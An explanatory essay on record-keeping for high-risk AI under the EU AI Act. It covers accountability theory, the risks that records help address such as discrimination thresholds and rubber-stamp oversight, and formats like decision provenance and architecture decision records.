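# AI governance toolkits and the records of decisions that high-risk AI requires

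## High-risk AI, governance toolkits and the records they depend on

AI governance means deciding who may build or use an AI system, on what conditions, and who is accountable for the result. Much of this work is record-keeping. Companies, hospitals and public offices that use AI for serious purposes record why they wanted a system, what data went into it, how they tested it and what it did once people relied on it. A growing number of templates and checklists, known as governance toolkits, guide them in what to record. Whether the toolkits cover the right things depends on what can go wrong with such systems and who will later need to find out what happened.

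### Which AI counts as high-risk

High-risk AI, in the ordinary sense, is AI whose failure or misuse can seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Union's AI Act makes high-risk AI a legal category with its own duties. Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so a system that seldom fails can still pose a grave risk if the failure is severe enough.

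An AI system can count as high-risk under the AI Act because of how it is used. The Act lists sensitive areas (eight, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur), including employment and essential services. A system can also count as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU safety legislation already covers and that an outside body must assess before sale. Neither set of duties applies yet. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

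Some hiring tools read CVs, compare them with a job description or with past hires, and give a recruiter the "top 5 candidates". The European Commission's *Employment* page, a set of worked examples, classifies such a tool as high-risk even though the recruiter may overrule it, because the ranking is a primary input to the decision and could place candidates of one gender or candidates with disabilities lower. A tool that only books the interviews is not subject to the high-risk duties, because it has no influence on who gets the job.

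The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classes as high-risk any credit-scoring system that turns a person's payment behaviour and income into a number used to decide on a consumer loan or mortgage. A system that only values the house offered as security is not in the high-risk class.

A medical device can be classed as high-risk AI because of product law. For example, a program that looks for tumours in scans is a product in its own right, and it is high-risk if the EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires an outside body to assess it. It must then meet the requirements of both the AI Act and medical device law, as Eglovitch reported in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (2026).

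The boundaries of the high-risk class are less clear than these examples suggest, and the Commission's interpretation of them is still a draft. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat software that tunes the flame in a household gas appliance as a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide, even though the software's purpose is energy efficiency. The legal class is also narrower than the ordinary meaning of its terms. Systems that handle claims under a health insurance policy fall outside the Act's insurance category, although the Commission concedes that their outcome might affect what the insured person gets from the policy. Deciding whether a system belongs in the class also creates a record, because a provider who relies on the exceptions for listed uses must still document that assessment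 before release. A recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms this requirement.

### Provider, deployer and affected person

The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. A software firm that sells a CV-ranking tool is a provider, and a supermarket chain that hires with it is a deployer. A bank that builds a scoring model for its own loan desk is both a provider and a deployer.

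The affected person is the job applicant, borrower or patient. *Article 3* mentions "affected persons" in its definition of AI literacy but does not define the term. During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed a definition, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, that covers a person or group "subject to or otherwise affected by an AI system". The term has that meaning from here on.

The deployer of an AI system is not always the organisation that makes the decision. In one of the European Commission's credit examples, an agency runs the scoring system and passes the score to a third party, which then grants or refuses a loan, a tenancy or a telephone contract. The agency is the deployer, but an applicant refused by a landlord may never have heard of it. Anyone who wants to understand that refusal needs records from at least two organisations, and from a third if the agency bought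 its system.

### The AI process and the choices in it

The AI process covers a system's whole life, from the decision to build it through data, training and testing to use, monitoring and retirement. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) divides most of this process into nine stages. People make consequential choices at each stage, and the right-hand column below gives one example per stage for an imaginary tool that ranks job applicants.

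| Stage | What people settle | A choice for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Value proposition | Whether AI improves on the present way of working | Rank by machine, or employ two more recruiters |
| Problem formulation | How a business need becomes a technical task | Let "good hire" mean a manager's rating after a year, or length of stay |
| Data collection | Which data to gather, sample and label | Train on ten years of past hires, or only on recent ones |
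| Data processing | How to clean the data and derive features from it | Treat a two-year gap in a CV as missing information, or as a warning sign |
| Statistical modelling | Which model to fit and which errors to penalise | Penalise a missed good candidate more heavily, or a recommended weak one |
| Testing | Whether the system runs correctly on varied inputs | Include foreign qualifications in the tests, or leave them out |
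| Validation | Whether performance is good enough for release | Fix the largest gap between men's and women's selection rates that the firm will tolerate |
| Deployment | How the model joins a larger decision process | Show recruiters the whole ranking, or only the top five |
| Monitoring | How staff track the system and respond to changes | Name who can switch the tool off, and after what drop in quality |

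Retirement, which follows the last item on this list, also requires decisions about when to withdraw the system and how much of its file to keep.

Dividing these choices into engineering and management is misleading. Someone who decides how to treat a gap in a CV is also deciding how to treat parents and people who have been ill. Setting a tolerable gap in selection rates means accepting a residual risk, the risk that remains after the team has taken its steps to reduce it. Many such choices are not deliberate. Kuehnert and colleagues note that collecting data can mean implicitly accepting other people's earlier choices about how to sample and label it.

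The provider usually makes the early choices and the deployer the late ones, and problems can arise when the two sets of choices conflict. Suppose the provider validated the ranking tool on the assumption that recruiters read the whole list, but the supermarket chain, short of time, shows them only five names. Each choice seems reasonable to the party that made it, and neither party will notice the mismatch unless someone wrote the assumption down and someone else read it.

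Even the names of the stages can mislead someone reading the file. Kuehnert and colleagues use "validation" to mean checking whether a system meets the criteria for release, including fairness. In *Article 3*, validation data are used to tune a system during development, and testing data provide the independent check before sale. A file that says only "validated in March" could therefore refer to either the release check or the tuning.

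### Records about a system and records from it

Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of record in *Accountability Capture*. Records *about* a system concern how people commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it, and include design notes, datasets, risk assessments, validation criteria and staff training manuals. Records *from* a system describe how it worked in practice, including its inputs, its outputs and what users did with it.

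The AI Act requires a provider to keep technical documentation describing the system's purpose, design, data, tests and risk management. The system itself automatically generates logs as it runs, recording inputs, outputs, human overrides and similar events.

The log and the provider's notes cannot replace each other. If a rejected applicant complained to the supermarket chain, a good log could establish that the tool scored her CV at 61 and placed her forty-eighth, and that the recruiter opened only the first five files. The log would not contain an explanation of why the score rewards long stays in one job. That explanation, if it exists, is in the provider's notes from two years earlier, which contain nothing about this applicant.

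Chappidi and colleagues treat how a record is captured as a separate matter from whether it comes from a system or is about it. Some recording happens automatically, and some needs a person to supply what a machine can't pick up, typically a reason. Their example is the commit message, the short note that a programmer types when saving a change to the code. The software stores the change automatically, but only the programmer can add the reason for it. Similarly, a log of a system in operation can register that a recruiter overrode the ranking at 10.42, but it will include the reason only if the recruiter entered one.

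A decision record is an account of one choice made by people in the AI process. It covers what they decided, who decided it, why, over which alternatives and within what limits. Its core is the rationale, meaning the reasons they had at the time, including why they rejected the alternatives.

Winecoff and Bogen (2024) point out in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* that "documentation" can mean either the act of documenting or the resulting document, and that the two can have different effects. The document informs people who did not take part in the work. The act may change what the participants do, for instance because a blank field prompts an unplanned discussion. A firm could therefore get some benefit from writing a document that no one ever opens. If it has software generate the document afterwards, it could end up with a decent document but miss that benefit.

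Winecoff and Bogen recommend recording details such as which ethical review took place and how annotators labelled the data during development, because these cannot be deduced from the system's components and may be very hard to reconstruct later. This is less urgent for a model's accuracy, which an engineer can measure again next year. A
record reconstructed late may also lack fidelity, meaning that it may not be true to what happened, even if every field in the form is filled in.

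Documentation also differs from transparency. A company may keep excellent internal records without sharing them, or publish a polished summary that omits the relevant parts. Winecoff and Bogen distinguish the two concepts for this reason.

### Accountability, and why it needs records

People who argue for better AI records usually appeal to accountability. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, once compared the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum may question the actor and judge its behaviour, and the actor can face consequences. Chappidi and colleagues are among the researchers who have applied this model to algorithms.

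The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum can be a court, a regulator, a parliament, a professional tribunal, a superior or a journalist. The consequences may be fines or a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish and relies on parliament to apply pressure. For Bovens, consequences must be possible, or the actor is merely providing information. Openness alone therefore falls short of accountability in his sense. A company that posts a description of its credit model on its website has not addressed any particular forum, and there may be nobody with the standing to ask a follow-up question.

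Bovens, Schillemans and Goodin (2014), in *Public Accountability*, describe two grounds on which a person has standing to demand an account. One is ownership, as when citizens question their representatives. The other is harm to one's rights or interests. A job applicant did not appoint the employer and cannot dismiss it, so the applicant's claim rests on harm, as do those of the borrower and the patient. In practice, such people will often need a court or a regulator to press the claim for them.

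Bovens's definition of accountability does not mention records. A minister can account to parliament from memory, and a forum can question witnesses. Still, the practice grew out of bookkeeping. Bovens and colleagues trace the English word to the Domesday survey of the 1080s, when William I had royal agents list the possessions in his realm, and they describe accountability as anchored in the mundane practice of record-keeping. Accountability for AI depends on records more than a minister's does, because of time, the numbers of people and the absence of witnesses.

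An account comes after the event. An applicant may complain two years after the team settled what "good hire" would mean, and by then the team's memories will have faded or shifted to fit the complaint. Decisions in large organisations also pass through many people, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. People often leave before anyone can see that their idea worked badly, so what the organisation does comes from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Bovens was writing about public bodies, but a model that one firm trains, another adapts and a third uses passes through more hands than most government decrees. Finally, the running system makes thousands of small determinations that no human observes, so the forum can ask about them only if the system logged them.

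A forum can get around the problem of many hands by holding the whole organisation responsible, which Bovens calls corporate accountability. The AI Act mostly works this way, since its duties fall on providers and deployers rather than named engineers. The regulator then does not have to find the individual at fault, but this approach does not show the regulator or the organisation which choice went wrong, and judging individuals fairly requires knowing what each of them contributed. Medical disciplinary tribunals try to establish this about physicians, but they would find it hard to do so for a data scientist whose reasoning nobody wrote down.

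Forums look for different things in a record: a court looks for legality, an auditor for correct procedure, and fellow professionals for the quality of the work. Chappidi and colleagues conclude that the right content depends on the relationship between the forum and whoever is accountable to it. The information should be relevant to that relationship, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the forum. For example, a fifty-page technical report may satisfy a researcher but be useless to a borrower.

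### What a governance toolkit is

A governance toolkit is a set of templates, checklists, questions, procedures or software that helps an organisation put AI governance principles into practice. The principle "AI should treat people fairly" gives a product manager no specific steps to follow. A toolkit contains the form on which the manager must name the groups that the AI system might disadvantage, and perhaps a procedure for measuring that disadvantage. Kuehnert and colleagues make a similar distinction between frameworks, which deal with the "what" and the "why", and tools, which deal with the "how". They add that an instrument can also be too narrow. For example, a team that checks one mathematical definition of fairness during testing has no guarantee that the system will be fair in use.

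Researchers produced the first widely known instruments of this kind, which were short documents about a single component. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, which describe the data behind a model. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short standard documents on a model's intended use, performance and limits. Variants followed for explanation methods and for whole systems. Official bodies were also developing instruments, at first mainly principles and guidance. A European Commission expert group issued ethics guidelines in 2019, and the British data protection regulator began work on an auditing framework for AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology released its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, with a companion playbook of suggested actions, and the EU published its AI Act in July 2024.

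Unlike a toolkit, a law is binding, and an authority can punish those who ignore it. Organisations mostly adopt toolkits by choice, or because a customer or head office insists, and completing one does not show that they have complied with the law. Under the AI Act, only harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, bring a legal presumption of conformity. By October 2026, the European Parliament's research service could identify only one for high-risk AI, on quality management. For most of what the Act will require, organisations preparing their files now therefore have to judge for themselves whether their template is good enough.

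## Which risks records are meant to reduce, and how

Whether a template is good enough depends on which harms its completed records should help someone avoid or put right. Researchers have not agreed on a list of those harms. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) report at least 74 competing taxonomies of AI risk. They argue that naming a risk is easier than turning it into a test of a real system, though their firm sells audits and so has an interest in this claim. Six risks bear closely on record-keeping because a particular record ought to help with each.

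A record can help in four ways. Prevention means writing or reading the record changes a choice before the system harms anyone. Detection means someone uses the record to notice a fault. Correction means the organisation then repairs, restricts or withdraws the system. Redress means a person who was harmed gets the decision reversed or receives compensation.

| Risk | Record that bears on it | Main route |
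|---|---|---|
| Discrimination from unexamined data or thresholds | Assumptions about the data, bias tests, reasons for each cut-off | Prevention, detection |
| Use outside the intended purpose | Statement of purpose and limits, passed from provider to deployer | Prevention |
| Unnoticed change after deployment | Logs, version history, test results from the time of release | Detection, correction |
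| Overseers who approve outputs without checking | Log of each review, including what the reviewer saw and changed | Detection, correction |
| Responsibility spread so widely that nobody answers for a harm | Decision records with names, dates and reasons | Correction, redress |
| Decisions that affected people cannot challenge | Record of the individual decision and the AI system's part in it | Redress |

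### Discrimination from unexamined data or thresholds

A ranking tool that learns from ten years of hires can reproduce the preferences of the managers who made them. *Article 10* of the AI Act (European Commission online edition) requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data measure, examine the data for bias and identify gaps. Suppose a team records that it measures a good hire by a manager's rating after one year. Someone may then ask whether managers rate men and women alike. If they ask before training, the team can still choose another measure.

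Thresholds are easier to overlook. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women who apply. Fifty men and 45 women pass a threshold of 60, but only 20 men and 10 women pass a threshold of 75. The usual measure of disparate impact divides the disadvantaged group's selection rate by the advantaged group's, so raising the threshold lowers the ratio from 0.90 to 0.50, although nobody's score has changed. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) makes the same point about credit scoring.

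Someone must also decide how low the ratio may fall. The American four-fifths rule, which *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes as the dominant US legal test for adverse impact, sets the limit at 0.80. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) sorts résumé-screening scenarios twice, once with that limit and once with a limit of 0.666 based on statistical significance. A scenario with a ratio of 0.70 counts as discriminatory under the four-fifths rule but not under the looser limit. A file that records only "passed the fairness test" is therefore close to useless. An auditor needs both cut-offs, and the reasons for them, to detect whether a team chose the numbers to suit the result.

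### Use outside the intended purpose

An accurate model can become unsafe when an organisation uses it for a task its developers did not have in mind. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) calls this use-case bias. For example, the supermarket chain might take a tool that its provider tested on job applicants and use it to choose which existing staff to make redundant.

The relevant record is the provider's instructions for use. Article 13 requires them to state the intended purpose and any foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 26 requires the deployer to take measures to follow them. The instructions can prevent misuse here only if someone at the supermarket chain checks the redundancy plan against them before it goes ahead.

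How much the statement of purpose rules out depends on how narrowly the provider wrote it. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a deployer's main duty regarding misuse is to follow the instructions, and the Act does not require deployers to anticipate new malicious uses. A purpose as broad as "supports decisions about staff" would rule out almost nothing, so it would allow the redundancy plan.

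### Unnoticed change after deployment

A provider can change a system by updating the model. The system's results can also change while the software stays the same, for instance when applicants start writing their CVs with a chatbot. To notice either change, staff need to know how the system performed at release, which version is running now and what it has been producing.

*Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the AI Act's logging rules, links types of records to the tasks they support. Logs of inputs and outputs let engineers detect drift, a gradual shift away from the system's earlier behaviour. Identifiers for datasets and training runs let them trace a fault back to the data behind it. If the share of women in the ranking tool's top five fell from 48% to 35% in a month, an engineer could check whether the fall began with an update. If so, the provider could restore the old version;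 otherwise, the engineer would look at the applications themselves. *Article 26* obliges a deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk to inform the provider and the authorities and to suspend its use.

Even researchers lose track of such changes. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, repeated its tests about five months later through a model alias, a name that can point to different versions of a model over time. Because nobody had fixed the version, the comparisons could not separate the effect of different settings from the effect of time. Labels and scores survived for only eight of the original 17 configurations. An accuracy test can be repeated only while the same model version is available and somebody knows which version it was.

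### Overseers who approve outputs without checking

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that human overseers be able to disregard or reverse a system's output. It also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions (the article is reproduced in part in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, 2025). *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names.

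Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors made with AI assistance to automation bias. The study was small and covered only one injury, but the participants were trained and knew the task.

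A log with 400 entries of "approved" does not help anyone find this problem. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running AI agents, would record more about each human decision: who approved it, with what authority, on what information, when and with what changes. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends examining how often reviewers reject or correct outputs, why they do so and how long they take. If a recruiter approved 400 rankings at four seconds each and changed none, a manager would have good reason to investigate, and perhaps to cut the workload.

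A high correction rate does not prove that oversight is good, since a recruiter might overrule the tool out of prejudice. *Just AI Governance* therefore combines such figures with a review of individual cases, which takes far more work than compiling the figures.

### Responsibility spread across many hands

Bovens's problem of many hands is worse when the people involved work for different companies. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from a privacy professionals' association, describes deployers who regard the evidence as "the vendor's job". A vendor can also say it has no control over how customers use its product.

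Records reduce this risk by showing who made a decision. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database, Article 12 requires the log to identify the people who verified a match.

An investigator could find the mismatch by comparing a signed validation report, which states that recruiters would read the ranking tool's whole list, with the supermarket chain's record of who chose to show only five names and why. The firms could then correct it, and a rejected applicant's lawyer would know where to direct a claim. Without both documents, each firm can blame the other, perhaps in good faith.

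The engineer who signed the test report may have had no say over the release date, so the AOS design includes the approver's authority as well as their name. Having to sign may also prevent some harm by making people more careful beforehand. This effect on behaviour is plausible but needs separate evidence.

### Decisions that affected people cannot challenge

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people who cannot see why a decision went against them cannot challenge it. Article 86 gives some of them a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. To answer the rejected applicant properly, the supermarket chain would need a record of her score, her rank and how the recruiter used them. She might then challenge the decision by explaining that the gap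 in her CV was parental leave.

Records of group fairness figures help against discrimination, but they describe a population and cannot explain a single decision, as *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing* stresses. A firm could publish an excellent bias audit and still be unable to explain its decision to an applicant.

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, calls an individual record a precondition for contesting a decision, because nobody can contest a rule or an input that is missing from the file. Brandes adds that the record creates neither a right to contest nor a procedure for doing so. Article 86 covers the listed uses but not regulated products, so a patient misdiagnosed with the help of a tumour-detection program would need another legal basis. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the article is likely to have limited practical effect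 because EU data protection law already contains a similar right.

A low number of complaints does not necessarily mean that there were few mistakes. *Just AI Governance* notes that people may not know how to complain, or may fear that complaining will count against them. It suggests also examining how long objections take to resolve, how many lead to a correction, and whether a different person reconsiders the case.

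### Four theories of how documentation could help

So far the case for records rests mostly on legal duties and on reasoning about what a reader could do with them. Winecoff and Bogen looked for the mechanisms researchers have proposed and for evidence that they work. They analysed 51 publications, of which 37 propose documentation frameworks and 22 are empirical studies, with some doing both. They began with a systematic review of documentation methods relevant to EU regulation, followed up references, asked experts and searched the archives of two computing conferences. They chose papers for relevance rather than by fixed criteria, and they acknowledge that other researchers might have drawn different conclusions from the same material.

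They identify four theories of change, or accounts of how documentation could improve governance. The most direct is that documentation informs later users. Before training a product on a dataset, a team can learn from its documentation that the people in the dataset never consented to such use. Instructions for use are based on the same idea.

Documentation could also help teams cooperate, since no single group oversees every stage of development. Even incomplete documentation can help with this. Winecoff and Bogen found that many practitioners skim what exists and then arrange a meeting, where having read it helps them ask better questions. This works less well when the people with the answers are at another company.

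Another theory is that documentation prompts ethical reflection, both in the people who fill in a form and in those who read it later. Shen and colleagues worked with Wikipedia communities and found that collaborative documentation led to better-informed decisions about the design and use of AI systems.

The broadest theory is that documentation improves practice. Developers who must justify a choice may make it more carefully. Notes on failed attempts can save the next team from repeating them, and records give auditors something to examine. Problems found before release are easier to fix thoroughly, because a team with a live service may have to settle for a quick patch or revert to an older version.

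Winecoff and Bogen describe the direct evidence that documentation improves governance outcomes as "limited". For 26 of the 37 frameworks in their list of publications, the only evaluation was a feasibility analysis, in which someone filled in the template for a real or invented example. Four had no evaluation. The empirical studies observed practitioners in a laboratory or at work, or examined published documents. None of these evaluations tracked a system's effects on applicants, borrowers or patients, so they could not detect a fall in actual harm.

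The theories also mainly concern the people who build AI systems. Winecoff and Bogen mention that recorded reasons could help users contest how they are treated, but neither this nor checking individual outputs is among the four theories. The review therefore gives more support to records of purpose and data than to records of human oversight or individual decisions.

### Why a record alone mitigates nothing

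A record reduces a risk only if someone with the power to act on it reads it and then acts. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, shows how records meant to reduce discrimination can fail to do so. The law requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year, post a summary and notify candidates.

Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all the public audits they could find up to November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report put the share that uses hiring software above 98%. Some of the gap may be lawful, because the duties apply only to jobs in one city and employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them (*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, 2024).

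When employers did post an audit, the city rarely found a problem with it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary of a state investigation, reports that the responsible city department reviewed 32 posted audits and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. They also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the department. The law allows penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but the department could not penalise violations it had missed.

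Better enforcement would not have obliged employers to stop using a tool with a poor audit result, because the three duties that DLA Piper lists are to audit, publish and notify. The 17 cases were possible breaches of the audit law, so they do not show how many applicants, if any, lost a job through discrimination.

With human oversight, someone reads the record but may be unable to act on it. Green (2022), as summarised in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people work with computers, and concluded that people generally could not perform the functions the policies gave them. An organisation following such a policy could have a complete set of approvals but very little oversight. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, describes how overloaded reviewers start signing off as a formality.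 Adding fields to the review form could make this worse by giving reviewers more work.

Sometimes an approval has no effect on whether the action goes ahead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends testing whether a rejection blocks every path to the action, because a click can record assent without controlling what the system does. It reports that an approval queue built to reserve certain decisions for people failed this test. Anyone who had relied on the queue's approvals would have been worse informed than someone who knew that no working control existed.

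Defenders of documentation can accept all of this. Winecoff and Bogen themselves call documentation a building block of governance, to be combined with other practices. Defenders reply that missing records are harder to fix than the other weaknesses. A regulator can later hire better readers, and a legislature can give them more power, but an organisation can seldom reconstruct a missing record of its own process, including reasons that nobody wrote down.

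A further weakness of a late reconstruction, Brandes argues, is that a reader cannot tell even an accurate one from a rationalisation. US courts address this problem when they review government agencies by judging an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones. The rule does not bind a supermarket chain, but the same reason for distrust applies, because people who already face a complaint have a motive to find better reasons than the ones they had.

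The New York case supports the defenders more than it first appears to. State auditors could find what the city had missed because the employers had posted their audits and the auditors read the same 32 documents properly. If an employer had commissioned no audit, a new one could test the current tool, but it could test the version that rejected an applicant in 2023 only if someone had kept that version and its data.

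The reply is much weaker for facts that an engineer can measure again, and it gives no reason to expect that anyone will read the records. The supermarket chain could preserve everything an investigator might want in 2028 and still go on rejecting the same applicants until then if no one at the chain looks at the file.

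## What a record of a decision must contain

Someone who opens the file needs more than the outcome of each choice. Suppose the supermarket chain uses a scoring tool for its graduate scheme, and 1,000 people apply, 600 in group A and 400 in group B. The tool gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. The hiring team has to choose the score above which an applicant gets an interview, and it tries two thresholds.

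| Threshold | Group A passing | Group B passing | Interviews | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 240 of 600 (40%) | 136 of 400 (34%) | 376 | 0.85 |
| 0.70 | 180 of 600 (30%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 260 | 0.67 |

The team picks a threshold of 0.70 to cut the number of interviews from 376 to 260. The only record of this decision is the entry "threshold 0.70" in the settings file.

A reviewer who opens the file a year later can confirm which threshold the system used. If the chain also kept the scores, she can recalculate the ratio and see that it falls below the 0.80 benchmark in the American four-fifths rule. But she can't find out whether the team knew this, whether anyone argued for 0.60, or who had the authority to decide. Researchers and software engineers have made several proposals that would give her more of this information.

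### Reviewability

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, start from English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. Judges generally examine how the decision was made rather than whether the outcome was right. They check whether officials considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, whether they handed the decision over entirely to someone else, and whether they appeared biased. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a reviewer can examine a decision involving AI much as a judge would, often without understanding how the model works internally. For instance, the reviewer can check for irrelevant factors by looking at which factors the designer selected, what the training data contained and what data staff entered about the applicant. The proposal borrows the courts' approach but does not address whether private firms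 should meet the legal standards for public bodies.

A process is reviewable in this sense if the organisation keeps records that let others assess both the whole process and individual decisions. Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages containing twelve steps in total.

Commissioning covers procuring the system, defining the problem and assessing the impact. Useful records include board minutes, supplier contracts, the reasons for wanting a system, the procedure it will replace, who carried out the impact assessment, and what changed as a result of the assessment.

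Model building includes data collection, pre-processing, training and testing. At this stage the organisation might record where the data came from, which stand-in measures the developers chose and why, which options they dismissed and how they defined success. Cobbe and colleagues illustrate the choice of a definition of success with a well-known dispute over an American model that predicted reoffending. Among defendants who committed no further offence, the model had rated black people as medium or high risk at over double the rate for white people. The model's developers replied that among defendants with the same score, roughly the same share of each group reoffended. In practice a model cannot satisfy both definitions of fairness, so the organisation needs to record which one the developers chose.

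The decision-making stage covers deployment, use and consequences. Its records would include staff training, the model's inputs and outputs, what users saw on screen and what happened to people afterwards. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what staff actually do, because daily practice tends to drift from the manual. The investigation stage consists of audit and disclosure. Its records include the reason for an audit, the auditors' findings, and which documents the organisation released to whom.

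Cobbe and colleagues do not want organisations to keep everything, because a reviewer may be unable to find the important page among thousands and records about people create privacy risks. They are equally worried about "unwitting opacity", where staff fail to record something because they don't realise anyone will need it. The twelve steps are meant to remedy this. They would probably help the graduate scheme, because the team would have to ask who might want an account of the threshold and what that person would need to know.

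The framework does not specify what the team should write. Cobbe and colleagues say they do not prescribe how to build a reviewable system, and they leave record formats to later guidance. A firm could follow every step and still end up with "threshold 0.70, approved by recruitment" as its only record of the decision.

### Traceability

Traceability is the ability to work back from what a system did to the choices that made it do so. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) includes data, configurations, decisions and responsible people among the things a reviewer should be able to trace. Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist, developed the idea in *Outlining Traceability* (2021) by examining how AI principles and policy documents from around the world use the word. For Kroll, traceability requires knowing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose.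 The records have to connect, so a reviewer of the graduate scheme should be able to go from a rejected applicant to the threshold, then to the pass rates the team looked at, and then to the aim of holding fewer interviews.

Other branches of engineering have long kept records of decisions. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, point out that makers of physical systems often keep a design history file of safety-relevant decisions. Software developers record decisions about changing goals only in ad hoc documents, if at all, except in heavily regulated products such as medical devices and flight-control software.

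Kroll and colleagues give an example of why the link between a goal and a measure matters. An American health-care model helped to allocate extra care to high-risk patients, and its developers used each patient's past health-care costs to estimate how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but still missed this. A trace from "find the sickest patients" to "predict costs" would have put the goal and the measure side by side, although someone would still have had to notice the difference.

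The trace should also include safety thresholds and the criteria for choosing which version of a model goes into use, both of which *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) lists as required. Current tools for tracking experiments and models capture only some of the links between components, and model cards and similar documents leave them out.

An unbroken trace may still lack a justification. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) finds that software standards define traceability ambitiously, in one case as the degree to which each element of a product establishes its reason for existing. In practice, organisations approximate it with ticket numbers, build numbers and consistent names, which show how things relate but not whether the reasons are good. At the supermarket chain, a ticket could link the threshold to the table of pass rates and the interview budget without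 showing that anyone had weighed the pass rates against the budget.

### Decision provenance

Investigators often cannot trace a decision from one organisation's system into another's. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, address this problem with methods from data provenance, the practice of recording where data came from, where they went and what happened to them. They propose recording the chain of inputs leading to a decision, the decision itself and its effects, along with the organisations involved at each point. They compare this to tracking parts through a supply chain.

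Suppose the graduate-scheme tool relies partly on an online test run by another company, and that company discovers it marked some answers wrongly. The supermarket chain could use provenance records to find which applicants had wrong scores and which rejections resulted from them. Without the records, it might have to rescore everyone, or might never learn that the error had reached its system.

Singh and colleagues describe two ways of capturing the information. Programmers can write the recording into an application, which then captures only what they thought to include. Alternatively, the underlying platform can monitor all the data that pass through it, which misses less but can produce records so large and complex that they are hard to use. With either method, the chain could identify every applicant the threshold excluded, but the team's reason for preferring 0.70 would be missing unless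 somebody entered it by hand.

The records are also hard to trust, because the organisations that produce them may be liable for what they reveal. There is also little evidence on how well the approach works in large deployed systems. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), researchers have described what people should be able to trace but have not mapped where tracing fails in the recommender system of a very large online platform.

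### Architecture decision records

Software teams already have a short format for recording reasons, the architecture decision record. Michael Nygard described it in *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), a post on the blog of the software company Cognitect. Each record is a text file of one or two pages about one important design choice. It has a short title and gives the context (the pressures on the team, described in neutral language), the decision, its status and its consequences, including the unwelcome ones. If the team later reverses the decision, it keeps the old file and marks it as superseded.

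Nygard had in mind developers who join a project and find a puzzling choice with no reasons recorded. They can accept the choice or change it, and either may turn out fine, but without the reasons they can't tell whether it will.

For the graduate scheme, the context would be that managers have time for 260 interviews. The decision would be to use 0.70, and the consequences would include 116 fewer interviews and a fall in the selection-rate ratio from 0.85 to 0.67. This record would take five minutes to write and would be far better than the line in the settings file.

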